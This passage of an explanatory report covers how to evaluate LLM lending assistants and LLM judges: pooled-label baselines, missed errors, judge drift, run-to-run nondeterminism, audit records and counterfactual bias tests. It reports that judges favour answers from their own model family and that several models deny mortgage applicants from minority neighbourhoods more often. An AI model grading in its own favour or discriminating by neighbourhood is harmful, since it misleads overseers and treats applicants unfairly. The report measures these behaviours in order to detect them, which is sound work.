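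The remedies take little enough work to be worth adopting anyway. A clearly defined "maybe" option removes much of the problem. Where forced-choice ratings already exist, collecting both forced-choice and fuller ratings for about 100 items worked almost as well as having fuller ratings for every item.

### How a pooled label flatters the judge

Suppose five officers score the clarity of a letter from 1 to 5, and their scores are 2, 3, 3, 3 and 4. The median is 3, and any two officers' scores differ by 0.8 points on average. Over many letters like this one, a model judge exactly as good as an officer would give a 2 one time in five, a 3 three times in five and a 4 one time in five. Its scores would differ from the median by 0.4 points on average, so it would seem twice as close to human opinion as the officers are to each other.

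The judge only appears to outperform the officers because it is compared with their median, which smooths out individual quirks and is easier to match than any single officer. For a fair comparison, the tester holds out each officer in turn and measures how far that officer is from the median of the other four. The average distance is 0.4, the same as the judge's.

*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) applied this held-out baseline to three existing tests of LLM judges in software engineering. People had rated 1,163 summaries of code (three raters each), 400 messages describing code changes (six raters) and 124 pieces of code for readability (nine raters). For each set, the researchers used the judge that the original study had found best (GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4 and Mistral Large). The scores are Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 is perfect agreement.

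| Quality rated | People with each other | Judge with pooled label | Held-out person with pooled label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary covers the code (Java) | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.84 |
| Summary covers the code (Python) | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| Summary is concise (Java) | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| Summary is concise (Python) | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.54 |
| Summary reads well (Java) | 0.49 | 0.22 | 0.52 |
| Summary reads well (Python) | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.56 |
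| Message says what changed | 0.57 | 0.41 | 0.65 |
| Message says why it changed | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Code is readable | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.40 |

The judge scores lower than the held-out person in all nine rows, although the gap for readability could be due to chance. In the last two rows, the usual comparison would have ranked the judge above people.

He and colleagues also grouped the items by how far the raters agreed. They split the messages into those on which all six raters gave the same score, those on which scores differed by one point, and those on which scores differed by two or more. When people rated how well the messages explained why the program had changed, half of the messages fell into the last group. On those contested messages, GPT-4 scored 0.63 and a held-out person scored 0.57, a difference that could be chance. People scored 0.40 with each other, and comparing GPT-4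 with that figure alone would make its judgment look superhuman.

Even the fair baseline has a flaw on contested items. If a tester selects only files on which two officers split between approve and decline, the officers' agreement with each other on those files is zero. A third officer choosing between the same two options will match exactly one of them on each file, and so match half of their decisions. She therefore appears to agree with them more than they agree with each other, even if all three are equally good. An LLM judge gets the same advantage because its scores weren't used to select the files.

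To remove this advantage, He and colleagues used three of the six raters to sort the messages and the other three to score them. GPT-4's lead over the held-out person was then only 0.03. The code summaries had too few raters to split this way, so the researchers put a person in the judge's place and used the other two raters to identify the contested summaries. In this set-up, GPT-4-turbo beat the human baseline by 0.26 for Java and 0.30 for Python, but the person beat the same baseline by 0.48 and 0.39. GPT-4-turbo's lead on contested summaries is therefore not evidence of better judgment.

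Newer models were not reliably better judges. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 each beat the original judge in at most four of the nine rows. Two methods that combine several model calls matched people on readability but fell well short on most other qualities. The three models' successors may do better, but a good result on one task evidently doesn't carry over to another.

He and colleagues propose Human-Ceiling Agreement as a single summary figure, where 0 is random scoring and 1 is the level of agreement among people. It gives most weight to items people agree on. The contested half of the messages explaining why a program changed carries only 17% of the weight, so a high figure is weak evidence about contested files.

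These data are about software, not finance, so a lender can't assume its own gaps will be the same size. The two distortions apply to lending too, because they come from the arithmetic of pooling and selecting. The held-out baseline needs at least four raters per item, and splitting the panel needs six.

### Judges that miss most errors

Agreement with people can also look high when a judge rarely objects. Jain and colleagues had 14 models judge comments on student programs. People had found about 7.5% of the comments invalid. Most of the models accepted more than 96% of the valid comments but caught fewer than 25% of the invalid ones.

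If a language model judge passes 96% of good letters and catches 25% of bad ones, then in a batch of 1,000 letters, 75 of them bad, it passes 888 of the 925 good letters and catches 19 of the bad ones. It is right 907 times, an accuracy of 91%. Passing every letter would give a higher accuracy, 92.5%, without catching any bad ones. A lender should therefore measure the two rates separately, on a sample with enough bad letters to show how often the judge misses them.

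Knowing both rates also lets the lender correct the total. If *g* is the true share of good letters, *T* the share of good letters the judge passes and *N* the share of bad letters it catches, then the share it passes overall is

*P* = *gT* + (1 − *g*)(1 − *N*)

which rearranges to *g* = (*P* + *N* − 1) / (*T* + *N* − 1). Here the judge passes 94.4% of letters, and the formula brings that down to 92.4%, close to the truth. But the denominator is only 0.21, so an error of one percentage point in *P* moves the answer by almost five. Jain and colleagues fitted a fuller version to all 14 judges at once, using human labels for five of the models that wrote comments, and got the maximum error down to 1.2%. They had to assume that a judge's two rates stay the same whichever model it is judging. The correction also can't identify which letters are bad.

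Even combining the 14 judges let most invalid comments through. A majority vote caught 19% of them, and rejecting a comment whenever at least four judges objected caught 31%. These judges date from 2025 or earlier and the task was feedback on code, so a current model reading credit letters may catch more.

### Better work or a more lenient judge

*Better Deck or Different Judge?* (Gibert, Despujols and Rochet, 2026) provides the evidence closest to finance. It studies a system that writes corporate banking presentations, such as credit reviews and financing pitches, using a mid-sized language model, a calculation engine, templates and automatic checks. Over eight rounds of development, LLM judges gave 17 presentations scores out of 100 and listed their defects, which the team used to improve the system. LLM judging therefore both guided the work and measured whether the system had improved.

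The language models gave different scores to identical presentations. When Claude Opus graded the same files twice, the average shifted by 2.0 points in one round and 1.1 in another, and Opus changed seven of 34 verdicts on whether a presentation was ready to send. A single presentation's score had to change by about eight points to stand out from this noise. Claude Sonnet then graded one round 11.8 points higher than Opus had, and passed five presentations that Opus had sent back. Five days later, Sonnet graded the same files 13 points lower than before and passed none of them. Gibert and colleagues couldn't find the cause, though the settings, the tools or the version of the model may have changed. Switching graders could have produced a larger apparent gain than any round of development did.

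To test whether the presentations had improved, the researchers had eight judges from six model families grade the first and seventh rounds. All eight scored the later versions higher, by 5.6 to 13.9 points, although the smallest gain could be due to chance. This is decent evidence of progress because most of the judges had not been used to guide the work. But after the fourth round, the changes in Opus's average were too small to distinguish from noise.

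The judges agreed much less about how good the final presentations were. The same 17 presentations averaged 75.5 when Sonnet scored them and 93.4 when Qwen, another model, did. Differences between judges accounted for 59% of the variation in scores, and differences between presentations for only 14%. A pass mark of 80 would therefore be meaningless unless the judge model and its settings were specified. No banker scored the presentations, so even where the judges agreed, bankers could have scored them differently.

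A lender comparing two versions of its assistant can limit this problem by using one judge with fixed settings and mixing old and new letters at random in each grading session. Gibert and colleagues also recommend repeating the grading, and regrading a shared set of documents whenever the judge changes.

### Variation between runs of the same judge

A language model grader's average score can stay stable between runs even when many of its individual judgments change. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, had GPT-4.1 compare the same two answers to each of 500 prompts at temperature zero, then repeated the comparison with nothing changed. The total score moved by about one point, but the outcome (win, tie or loss) changed on 21% of the prompts. In one pair of runs, 56 outcomes moved towards one model and 49 towards the other, so the changes mostly cancelled out. Close calls were the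 most likely to change. A rerun changed 43% of exact ties but only about 5% of the clearest outcomes.

Repeatable scores aren't necessarily better. When Yorke asked the judge for a verdict without reasoning, and dropped some other instructions, a rerun changed only 6% of outcomes. But the judge called a tie on 44% of prompts, up from 19%, and 42% of its outcomes differed from those under the original instructions. The experiment doesn't show which version was right.

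How much a judge's scores vary between runs depends on the judge and the task. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) found scores that were "almost arbitrary in the worst case". By contrast, most of the judges that graded essays in *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) were reliable after a single run, but their scores were biased, each in its own direction. The paper concludes that "replication sharpens a biased estimate". *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) ran each question 50 times and found little further benefit from repeating a judgment after about 20 runs.

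Repetition is therefore a sensible first step, but it isn't enough. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) recommends checking that a judge scores consistently under differently worded instructions before comparing it with people. If it doesn't, the comparison partly depends on which wording the tester happened to use.

### Preference for related models

The lender may also be tempted to build its judge from the same model as its assistant. Any resulting bias in the scores is hard to measure because, as *Beyond the Surface* (2025) points out, a model that scores its own answers highly may simply have written better answers.

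In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) kept the answers fixed and changed the judge. They used four families of openly available models, and no judge scored its own answers. The Qwen judge gave Qwen answers 16 points more support than it gave other families' answers, while the Yi judge treated Yi answers much like those of other families. But the other judges also rated Qwen's answers highly and Yi's poorly, so these results don't show by themselves that only the Qwen judge was biased.

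| Answers from | Support from the same family's judge | Average support from the other judges | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 points |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 points |

The two judges favoured their own families equally. Across all four families, the advantage ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points, and it persisted when Awuni and colleagues controlled for human ratings of quality. Familiarity may explain much of it. Judges predicted text from their own family more easily, and controlling for this reduced the advantage by 61%, although that doesn't prove familiarity was the cause.

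The judges also picked a different winner in 55% of pairs when the researchers swapped the order of the two answers. Noise alone would change the winner in at most 50% of pairs, so the judges were partly responding to position. A lender that has a judge compare two letters should run the comparison in both orders.

Other studies mostly agree that judges favour answers from their own or related models. *CAREBench* (2026) found that judges built from Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 were modestly more lenient towards related models. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers, two weaker Claude models hardly did, and Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, hiding the author's name removed only about 8% of the bias. A judge from a different model family is a better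 precaution, but it can still be too lenient overall.

### When a judge can replace, screen for or supplement people

He et al. advise against claiming that a language model judge can replace people beyond the tasks and levels of consensus where it has proved reliable, and they recommend keeping people on contested items. For the lender, this means deciding for each question whether the model can replace human graders.

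A language model judge could replace raters on a question that officers answer the same way, such as whether a letter names any reason. It should first match a held-out officer on the lender's own letters and catch an acceptable share of the bad ones. It should also come from a different model family than the assistant. The lender has to keep the judge's version and instructions fixed, and repeat the test against human scores if either changes. Even then, the judge is safer for estimating an average than for deciding about one letter, because a rerun may change the verdict.

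Screening means that people read only what the judge flags. This saves work, but it fails if the judge misses most errors. In the example of 1,000 letters, the judge passes 944, of which 56 (6%) are bad. The share before screening was 7.5%, so screening barely lowers the risk for officers who skip the passed letters. They should also read a random sample of those letters to estimate how many are bad.

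Ehara (2026), in *Predicting Disagreement with Human Raters in LLM-as-a-Judge Difficulty Assessment*, used a separate, smaller model to predict which of a judge's difficulty ratings for 10,004 English sentences would differ from a human rater's. Of the 20 ratings it flagged most strongly, 17 to 20 did differ, depending on the judge and the rater. Over the whole set, its ranking was only slightly better than chance. Officers can use a screen like this to choose what to read first, but they can't rely on it to find every disagreement.

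On contested questions, such as whether the electrician's income will continue, a model judge should only supplement the officers. If it flags the two-year average, an officer can recheck the file. The lender should keep the judge's score out of the panel's results and never use it to break a tie between officers, because a judge's verdict is most likely to change from one run to the next on close calls.

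## When the same case gets different answers on different runs

Like a model judge, a lending assistant can change its answer between runs, but here the change decides whether somebody gets a loan. When the electrician's application gets "approve" on one run and "decline" on the next, random sampling is the most obvious possible cause, and five others can have the same effect.

| Cause | What differs between the runs | What the lender can do |
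|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | The draw of each token | Lower the temperature |
| Batching | The order of additions inside the model | Use software that keeps the order fixed |
| Retrieval order | Which policy passages the model reads first | Break ties by a fixed rule |
| Wording of the instructions | "Assess this file" instead of "review this file" | Fix the wording, and test other wordings before approval |
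| Irrelevant details | The applicant's name, or the format of a date | Leave the detail out, or test the effect of changing it |
| Model version | The model itself | Stay on one version, and retest after every change |

Some providers no longer let users reduce variation between runs by setting the temperature to zero. *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (Han, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 rejects any request that does so.

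To narrow down the cause, the lender can store the exact text that reached the model and send it again several times. If the answers still vary, the cause is sampling or batching. If they don't, the lender can rerun the whole assistant, so that it searches the credit policy and calls its other tools again. Any new variation comes from those steps. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) likewise separates a live rerun from a controlled one with frozen tool responses, and warns that frozen responses need a rule for what happens when the agent sends a different request the second time.

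Retrieval order matters because an assistant that looks things up ranks passages by relevance, and two passages with equal scores can arrive in either order. Khatchadourian and Franco (2025), in *LLM Output Drift*, a study from IBM, broke such ties by document section and then by passage number. It isn't clear how much this helped, because the main text attributes variation in earlier runs to retrieval order, but the appendix reports that changing the order made no difference at temperature zero.

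### How batching changes an answer at temperature zero

Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. With three significant digits, 1,230 + 4 makes 1,234, which rounds to 1,230, and adding another 4 gives 1,230 again. But adding the two 4s first makes 8, and 1,230 + 8 makes 1,238, which rounds to 1,240.

A language model does an enormous number of such additions to score each token. Many people assumed that the order varied at random, because a graphics chip does many calculations at once and adds whichever result is ready first. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* showed that this is not the main cause. Repeating one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on such a chip gave the same result to the last digit every time. The order changes for another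 reason:

1. A server collects requests that arrive at about the same time and processes them together, as a batch.
2. In a large batch, there is enough work for each of the chip's cores to do whole sums by itself. In a small batch, some cores would sit idle, so the software splits a sum among several cores and then adds up their partial results.
3. Splitting a sum changes the order of the additions, so the token scores differ slightly.
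4. The leading token usually stays ahead, but if two tokens are almost tied, the difference can put the other one first.
5. The model continues from the changed text, and the two answers drift apart.

The size of a batch depends on how many other people are using the service. The answer the electrician gets can therefore depend on how busy the server was when the lender sent her file, even though no information passes into it from other people's requests.

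To measure the effect, the lab gave a model with 235 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 distinct answers, the most common of which appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

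The lab then replaced the routines that do the additions with versions that add in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers came out identical. The new routines were slower, and in a separate test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds with the best version of them, compared with 26 seconds with the usual software. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar option for another serving program. A lender that runs its own model can switch on such an option, but one that buys access to a model over the internet depends on what the provider offers.

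### Four ways to measure variation

The answers "Queens, New York" and "New York City" are worded differently, but both are true. Whether a lender should worry about such a difference depends on what the lender is measuring.

The strictest measure, identical text, is the share of runs that match character for character. It counts "your income" and "the income you reported" as different, so it is a poor measure of whether customers get different treatment.

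A second measure is whether the answers contain the same facts. Khatchadourian and Franco compared the sources each answer cited and the numbers it contained, ignoring numerical differences of up to 5%. At that tolerance, debt ratios of 39% and 40.5% would count as the same, although only the first is within the lender's limit.

The decision flip is the measure closest to the customer's experience. A lender can report the share of pairs of runs that disagree, or the share of cases on which any run disagreed with the others. The second figure grows with the number of runs. Khatchadourian calculates that if a system gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, three runs will all agree 73% of the time, but eight runs only 43%. A vendor that reports "the same decision on 73% of cases" should therefore also report how many times it ran each case.

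None of these measures considers whether the answers are right. If each run on a case is correct with probability *p*, independently of the others, then over *k* runs

probability that every run succeeds = *p*ᵏ

probability that at least one run succeeds = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

If a model has a probability *p* = 0.9 of success on each of eight independent runs, it has a 43% chance of succeeding on all of them and an almost 100% chance of succeeding on at least one. The chance of at least one success is useful to a programmer, who can test eight versions of some code and keep one that works. A lender can't test loan recommendations this way, and the applicant gets only one, so the relevant figure is the chance of success on every run.

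These formulas apply to one case at a time. Suppose an assistant is always right on 80 of 100 files and right half the time on the other 20. Its average accuracy is 90%, and it should get about 80% of the files right on all eight runs. Applying the formula to the average accuracy would incorrectly give 43% (0.9^8).

### A few unstable cases or slight instability everywhere

A lender runs 100 applications through a language model twice, and about ten get a different decision the second time. If an application gets its less common answer with probability *m*, two runs disagree with probability 2*m*(1 − *m*). The ten changes could occur because 20 applications get each answer half the time and the other 80 never change, since 20 × 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 10. They could also occur because every application has a 5.3% chance of getting its less common answer, since 100 × 2 × 0.053 × 0.947 is also about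 10. Running each application ten times would show which explanation is right.

| | 20 coin-flip files | 5.3% chance on every file |
|---|---|---|
| Files that change between two runs | 10 | 10 |
| Files with the same decision in all ten runs | 80 | 58 |
| Files that split nine to one | Fewer than 1 | 32 |
| Files that split more evenly | About 20 | 10 |
| Chance of the less common answer after a majority vote of five runs | Still 50% on the 20 files | 0.14% on every file |

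Two runs would agree 90% of the time in both situations, so the agreement rate can't show which one the lender faces. In the first, taking a majority vote across runs doesn't help, because the majority of five coin flips is as random as a single flip. The lender should find the 20 files and send them to a credit officer. In the second, a majority vote nearly eliminates the problem, although the lender still has to decide which run's reasons to give the applicant. The number of runs needed and how to pool them depend on the size of the test.

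*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges (2026)* put the same grading questions to a model five times. On one set, the model's verdict changed for about 3% of the questions, and in all of these its average probability was within 0.1 of an even split. Yorke's model judge followed the same pattern. A lender should expect this variation in close calls like the electrician's file.

### IBM's study of output drift

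*Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (2024) found that accuracy could vary by up to 15% between runs at settings meant to remove randomness, such as temperature zero, according to a summary by the IBM researchers Khatchadourian and Franco. In November 2025, they examined the same problem in financial work.

They gave five models three tasks: answering questions from banks' annual reports, turning a question into a database query, and writing a short client summary with a fixed disclaimer. They ran each combination of model, task and temperature 16 times, for 480 runs in all. The table gives the share of runs at temperature zero that produced identical text.

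| Model | Questions on annual reports | Database queries | Client summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-3-8B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral-Medium-2505 | 56% | 100% | 88% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |

The number in most of the names is the model's size in billions of parameters. Khatchadourian and Franco concluded that larger models are less consistent. They rated the two small models suitable for "all regulated tasks" and labelled the largest "non-compliant".

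The results don't support such broad labels. With 16 runs, the 95% confidence interval for the 12.5% figure is 3.5% to 36.0%, and for 100% it is 80.6% to 100%. A result of "100% consistency" doesn't show that a model always gives the same answer, because a model that gave a different answer one time in ten would still produce 16 identical answers in a row about 19% of the time. The gap between the small models and GPT-OSS-120B, however, is much too large to be due to chance.

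The study also measured differences in text. It lists decision flips among its metrics but reports no results for them, and none of the three tasks involves a decision about a customer. Two of GPT-OSS-120B's answers would count as inconsistent whether they differed in one word or in an important figure.

Size is the least convincing explanation. The five models also differed in developer and design, and Qwen ran on a local machine while the others ran on IBM's cloud service. If size were the cause, consistency should fall gradually as models grow, but on database queries it was perfect up to 70 billion parameters and then dropped sharply. GPT-OSS-120B had the same low score on every task, which could just as easily be due to that model's design or to how IBM's service ran it.

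The Feynman experiment is stronger evidence because it changed only the software. After the change, a model almost twice as large as GPT-OSS-120B gave one answer instead of 80 distinct ones. Khatchadourian and Franco knew of this work and accepted that special software might help in theory, but they still called variation in very large models "an emergent property of model architecture".

The authors work for IBM, which makes Granite, so their employer stood to gain from Granite's top-tier rating and from the advice that banks prefer small models. But Qwen, which IBM doesn't make, earned the same rating, and others can check the measurements because the code is public. The compliance labels, however, are a judgment that the measurements alone can't justify.

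### Newer models and agents

Later work from the same IBM group is more careful and measures decisions. In *Replayable Financial Agents*, Khatchadourian analysed records of agents handling 50 invented transaction alerts and 50 invented data errors. An agent here is a model that can call tools, for example to look up a customer's profile. At temperature zero with a fixed random seed, the Qwen model that the first study had cleared for all regulated tasks made the same decision in all eight runs on every transaction alert, but on only 47 of the 50 data errors. Claude Sonnet 4, which ran each case three times, made the same decision every time on 84% of the data errors but used the same sequence of tools on only 26%.

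These rates are approximate. When the software couldn't find a decision in an agent's answer, it filled in a default one without recording that it had done so. Some of the repeated decisions may therefore be defaults.

In *DFAH-Bench*, Khatchadourian (2026) fixed this fault and tested two newer models on the same kinds of task in July 2026, running each case three times. The table shows the average share of runs that gave the most common result for their case.

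| | GPT-5.6 Terra | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Same decision | 95.1% | 94.2% |
| Same tools in the same order | 69.4% | 66.9% |
| Same tools, inputs and results | 51.5% | 45.0% |

The first row understates how often decisions changed between runs, because a case whose three runs split two to one still scores 67%. If every split was two to one, the decision changed in about 15% of GPT-5.6 Terra's cases and 17% of Claude Sonnet 5's.

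The lower rows show that an agent can make the same decision each time without doing the same work. In all three runs on one data error, Claude Sonnet 5 called the same four tools in the same order and escalated the case to a person. But in one run it searched the history with a different phrase and found nothing, while in the other two it found a record of 50 similar cases. A lending assistant could likewise decline the same applicant in two runs but find the relevant policy exception in only one. Some differences don't matter, such as the order in which an agent does two independent checks. Nobody outside the project has judged which of the observed differences would matter in practice.

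Other 2026 measurements range from almost no variation to quite a lot. In Han's 960 runs of Claude Opus 5 on 32 invented financial cases, the model departed from its usual decision once. It referred a clear credit approval because of a single late payment, a reason that a careful officer might also have given. *Pinned and Still Unstable (2026)* reran four model judges ten times each on the same questions and found flip rates from 0.13% for a Haiku model to between 5% and 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In *To Jev or Not to Jev (2026)*, four of five models built to choose between fixed options made the same choice on all 50 repeated questions, and the fifth did so on 96%.

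The difference in tasks probably explains part of the gap between Han's result and Khatchadourian's. Han's cases each needed one short response, with the model's extended reasoning switched off. Khatchadourian's agents reasoned, chose tools and read the results, so a small early difference had more chances to grow. The cases differed too, and a test of clear cases will show few flips. A lender therefore can't apply a flip rate from someone else's test to its own files.

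Adding steps can also change the decisions. Han ran a small model at temperature zero, first alone and then as a chain of ten agents that passed reports to one another. Each version made the same decisions on every run, but the two versions agreed on only 16 of the 32 cases. A lender that splits its assistant into several agents therefore has to test it again, even if it keeps the same model.

### Does an audit need the same answer twice?

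Khatchadourian and Franco base their case against large models on an argument as well as a measurement. They argue that a bank can't use large models for regulated work because audits need reproducible decisions and large models' outputs vary. *Deterministic Decisions for High-Stakes AI (2026)*, which concerns advice to students, goes further and holds that any flip rate above zero makes audit trails unreliable.

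"Reproducible" has two meanings here. *Replay* means showing the stored record of what the system received and produced. *Running again* means producing a new answer from the same input. (Khatchadourian uses "replay" for the second.) Suppose an auditor asks in September why the lender declined the electrician in March. The lender can replay the March decision from its records, however much the model varies. If it runs her file again and gets an approval, the March record is still accurate. Lenders already keep credit officers' notes because they can't rerun an officer's decision.

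The regulators Khatchadourian and Franco cite don't clearly ask for more than this. The two authors quote the Financial Stability Board on "consistent and traceable decision-making", the Bank for International Settlements on "clear accountability across the AI lifecycle", and the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission on "proper documentation of AI system outcomes". The last two phrases concern responsibility and records. "Consistent" is relevant to decision flips, but a system can decide consistently without using the same words each time. The cited works are reports, research papers and staff guidance, and none of the three bodies supervises a US consumer lender.

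Replay only works if the record is complete. For the assistant, that means the documents as the model received them, the instructions, the model version, every search and its results, the full output and the decision that the software extracted from it. In *DFAH-Bench*, Khatchadourian deleted either the first tool call or every tool call from the records of 48 runs. The records still agreed with one another perfectly, because they all lacked the same thing. Checking each record against a list of required tools caught only half the deletions. Comparing it with a second log, written as each tool finished, caught all of them. But both logs came from the same program, so the comparison would have missed an error that affected both.

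A complete record shows what the assistant did, but not necessarily why. *AI Agent Observability in Finance (2026)* proposes treating an agent's own explanation of its decision as a claim to test against the records. Some of those tests require running the system again with one fact changed, so the lender needs the version that made the decision.

Han shows the difference with an ordinary statistical credit model, which has no randomness. The first version gave one applicant a risk score of 0.558 and denied the loan, because the cut-off was 0.55. After routine retraining on more data, the new version scored the same applicant 0.549 and referred the file. The new version can't be used to explain the old denial. Because the old version was still available, Han could change one factor at a time and confirm that each stated reason had affected the decision.

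So the first premise is only partly true. The second, that large models' outputs vary, is true of most services today, but the Feynman experiment shows that software can remove the variation. The argument also needs an unstated premise, that a more repeatable model makes acceptable decisions. The authors acknowledge that their study measured "repeatability, not correctness".

A model that gives the same answer on every run is not necessarily right. In Han's test, the most extreme example, a three-billion-parameter model running at temperature zero on 32 real credit applications produced exactly the same record for each file on every run. It approved all 32 applicants, including 12 whom the statistical model had denied. In *DFAH-Bench*, two models decided whether a banking agent had permission to act, under written rules with known answers. The more consistent model repeated its verdicts 98.7%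 of the time, against 93.1% for the other, but was right only 54.5% of the time, against 82.6%. In 46 of the 108 situations, the more consistent model gave the same wrong answer every time.

The argument is right that if a second run could have approved the electrician, chance decided her application, and a perfect record of the first run doesn't make that fair. This is a good reason for the lender to measure how often decisions change between runs and have officers decide the applications where they do. It doesn't require identical text or rule out large models.

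### New versions of the same model

Keeping records is more important because hosted models change. Han put the same 32 cases to four releases of Claude Opus that came out over 185 days. The second release made the same decisions as the first. The third and fourth each differed from the first on three cases, though not the same three. Every change was towards caution, such as from "buy" to "hold". The newer decisions may well have been better, but a lender whose model changed in this way would be applying a stricter credit policy that nobody had approved.

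An average can hide changes like these. When Han retrained the statistical credit model, its overall ability to separate good risks from bad barely changed (0.7901 before and 0.7899 after, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). But 23 of 1,937 applicants got a different decision, and all 23 had originally been within about 0.016 of a cut-off. Before switching versions, a lender should compare the decisions file by file and have an officer review those that changed.

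### Changing only what should not matter

A system that always gives the same file the same answer can still treat similar people differently, because no two applicants submit identical files. If the electrician's file is close to the point where the assistant switches from approve to decline, setting the temperature to zero gives her the same answer on every run, but a different surname or date format could still reverse it. To detect this, the tester changes a detail that shouldn't matter and checks whether the decision changes.

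*Hidden in the Reasons* did this with real US mortgage applications. The researchers took applications that lenders had turned down in neighbourhoods with large Black, Hispanic or Asian populations. They kept every fact about the applicant and the loan, but replaced the neighbourhood's figures with those of a mostly White neighbourhood with a similar income level in the same metropolitan area. They gave the resulting 8,373 pairs to four models with seven or eight billion parameters each.

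Three of the four models denied the minority-neighbourhood version more often. The largest gap was for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, where Llama-3.1-8B denied 54.7% of the original applications but 34.0% of the same applications with a White neighbourhood. The fourth model, Mistral-7B, had almost no gap in its decisions, although it listed more reasons for denial when assessing the minority-neighbourhood versions.

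Instructions to be fair did not reliably reduce the gap. Telling Llama-3.1-8B to ignore the neighbourhood cut its average gap from 12.0 to 5.6 percentage points, but telling it to act as a fair-lending examiner raised the gap to 14.1. A general instruction to avoid discrimination raised Qwen2.5-7B's gap from 4.1 to 6.8 points. The prompts didn't use the message format each model was trained on, which may have affected how closely the models followed these instructions.

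These gaps may not carry over to a real lender. The models had no credit scores or employment histories, so they may have relied more on the neighbourhood than they would with a full file. The neighbourhood incomes within each pair were similar but not identical. The models were also much smaller than the ones a lender would probably buy, and the researchers name testing larger commercial models as a next step.

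They also ran each version only once, assuming that outputs at temperature zero don't vary. Batching makes that assumption doubtful, but it can't explain the main result, because random flips would turn approvals into denials about as often as the reverse and would mostly cancel out over thousands of pairs. In a test with a few hundred files, or one that counts every changed decision in either direction, random flips can easily be mistaken for bias.

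The lender therefore needs a baseline, such as the one in *EQUITRIAGE (2026)*, a test of gender bias in hospital triage. As well as changing patients' gender, the researchers replaced some names with others from the same gender and racial group, such as "Keisha" with "Aaliyah". If a swap like that changes as many decisions as a swap between groups, the model is reacting to any change in the text rather than to the group.

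Suppose the lender tests 500 files in this way.

| What changed between the two runs | Approve became decline | Decline became approve | Net shift towards decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 10 | 0 points |
| Name, same group | 12 | 11 | 0.2 points |
| Name, different group | 40 | 10 | 6 points |

The first row measures ordinary run-to-run variation, and the second shows that a new name adds little to it. In the third row, the difference between 40 and 10 matters more than the total of 50 changed decisions. If the split were 25 and 25, the lender would have no evidence of a shift against either group, but applicants' names would still be affecting loan decisions.

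Evaluators should also test whether formatting changes a model's answers. In *DFAH-Bench*, Khatchadourian changed only the layout of the data given to the two permission models, then subtracted the changes in answers that occurred when the same input was repeated. The model that gave more consistent answers to repeated inputs was about eight percentage points more sensitive to layout. Both layouts were valid. A lender that had only rerun identical files would have picked the model that was less stable when the layout changed.

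A lender also has to repeat these tests when the model changes, because a bias can reverse direction. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) sent each of 14 models more than 24,000 pairs of job applications, with names that suggested different racial groups. The models ranged from GPT-3.5 to current ones, and the direction of the racial gap shifted between the 2023 and 2024 models. These were hiring decisions, so the size of the gaps may not apply to loans. But a lender that corrected for one model's bias and then upgraded could end up correcting in the wrong direction.

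## How large the test must be and where to set the pass mark

A test result depends partly on luck: which files the lender picked, which officers scored them and which run it recorded. A bigger test reduces that luck only if the lender adds more of what causes it, whether that is files, officers or runs. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to balance statistical power against budget when choosing how many cases and runs to use, but its guidance doesn't cover how to interpret the results. So the lender has to work out for itself how big the test should be and what result is good enough.

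### Four sources of error in one average

Suppose the lender tests how well the assistant summarises loan files by having every officer score every summary from 0 to 100. Each score then has five parts: the overall average, how easy the file is, how generous the officer is, how that officer reacts to that file, and random variation between runs.

The variance of a quantity is the square of its standard deviation, and averaging *n* independent draws divides the variance by *n*. A test with *I* cases, *R* raters and *K* runs per case contains *I* draws of difficulty, *R* draws of generosity, *I* × *R* reactions and *I* × *K* runs. If all of these are independent, their variances add up:

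Var(average) = σ²(case)/*I* + σ²(rater)/*R* + σ²(case-by-rater)/(*IR*) + σ²(run)/(*IK*)

The square root of this is the standard error, the typical gap between the test's average and the average the lender would get from an endless supply of similar files, officers and runs. The formula leaves out a residual for officers who react differently to different runs on the same file. That residual shrinks as *I* × *R* × *K* grows, so it is usually tiny. The approach, generalizability theory, comes from educational testing, and *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) applies it to language models that act as raters.

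Suppose the standard deviations are 20 points between files, 6 between officers, 12 for an officer's reaction to a particular file and 10 between runs. The table shows how much each source adds to the variance.

| Test | Files | Officers | Reactions | Runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 files, 3 officers, 1 run | 2.00 | 12.00 | 0.24 | 0.50 | 3.8 |
| 200 files, 3 officers, 5 runs | 2.00 | 12.00 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 3.8 |
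| 400 files, 3 officers, 1 run | 1.00 | 12.00 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 3.7 |
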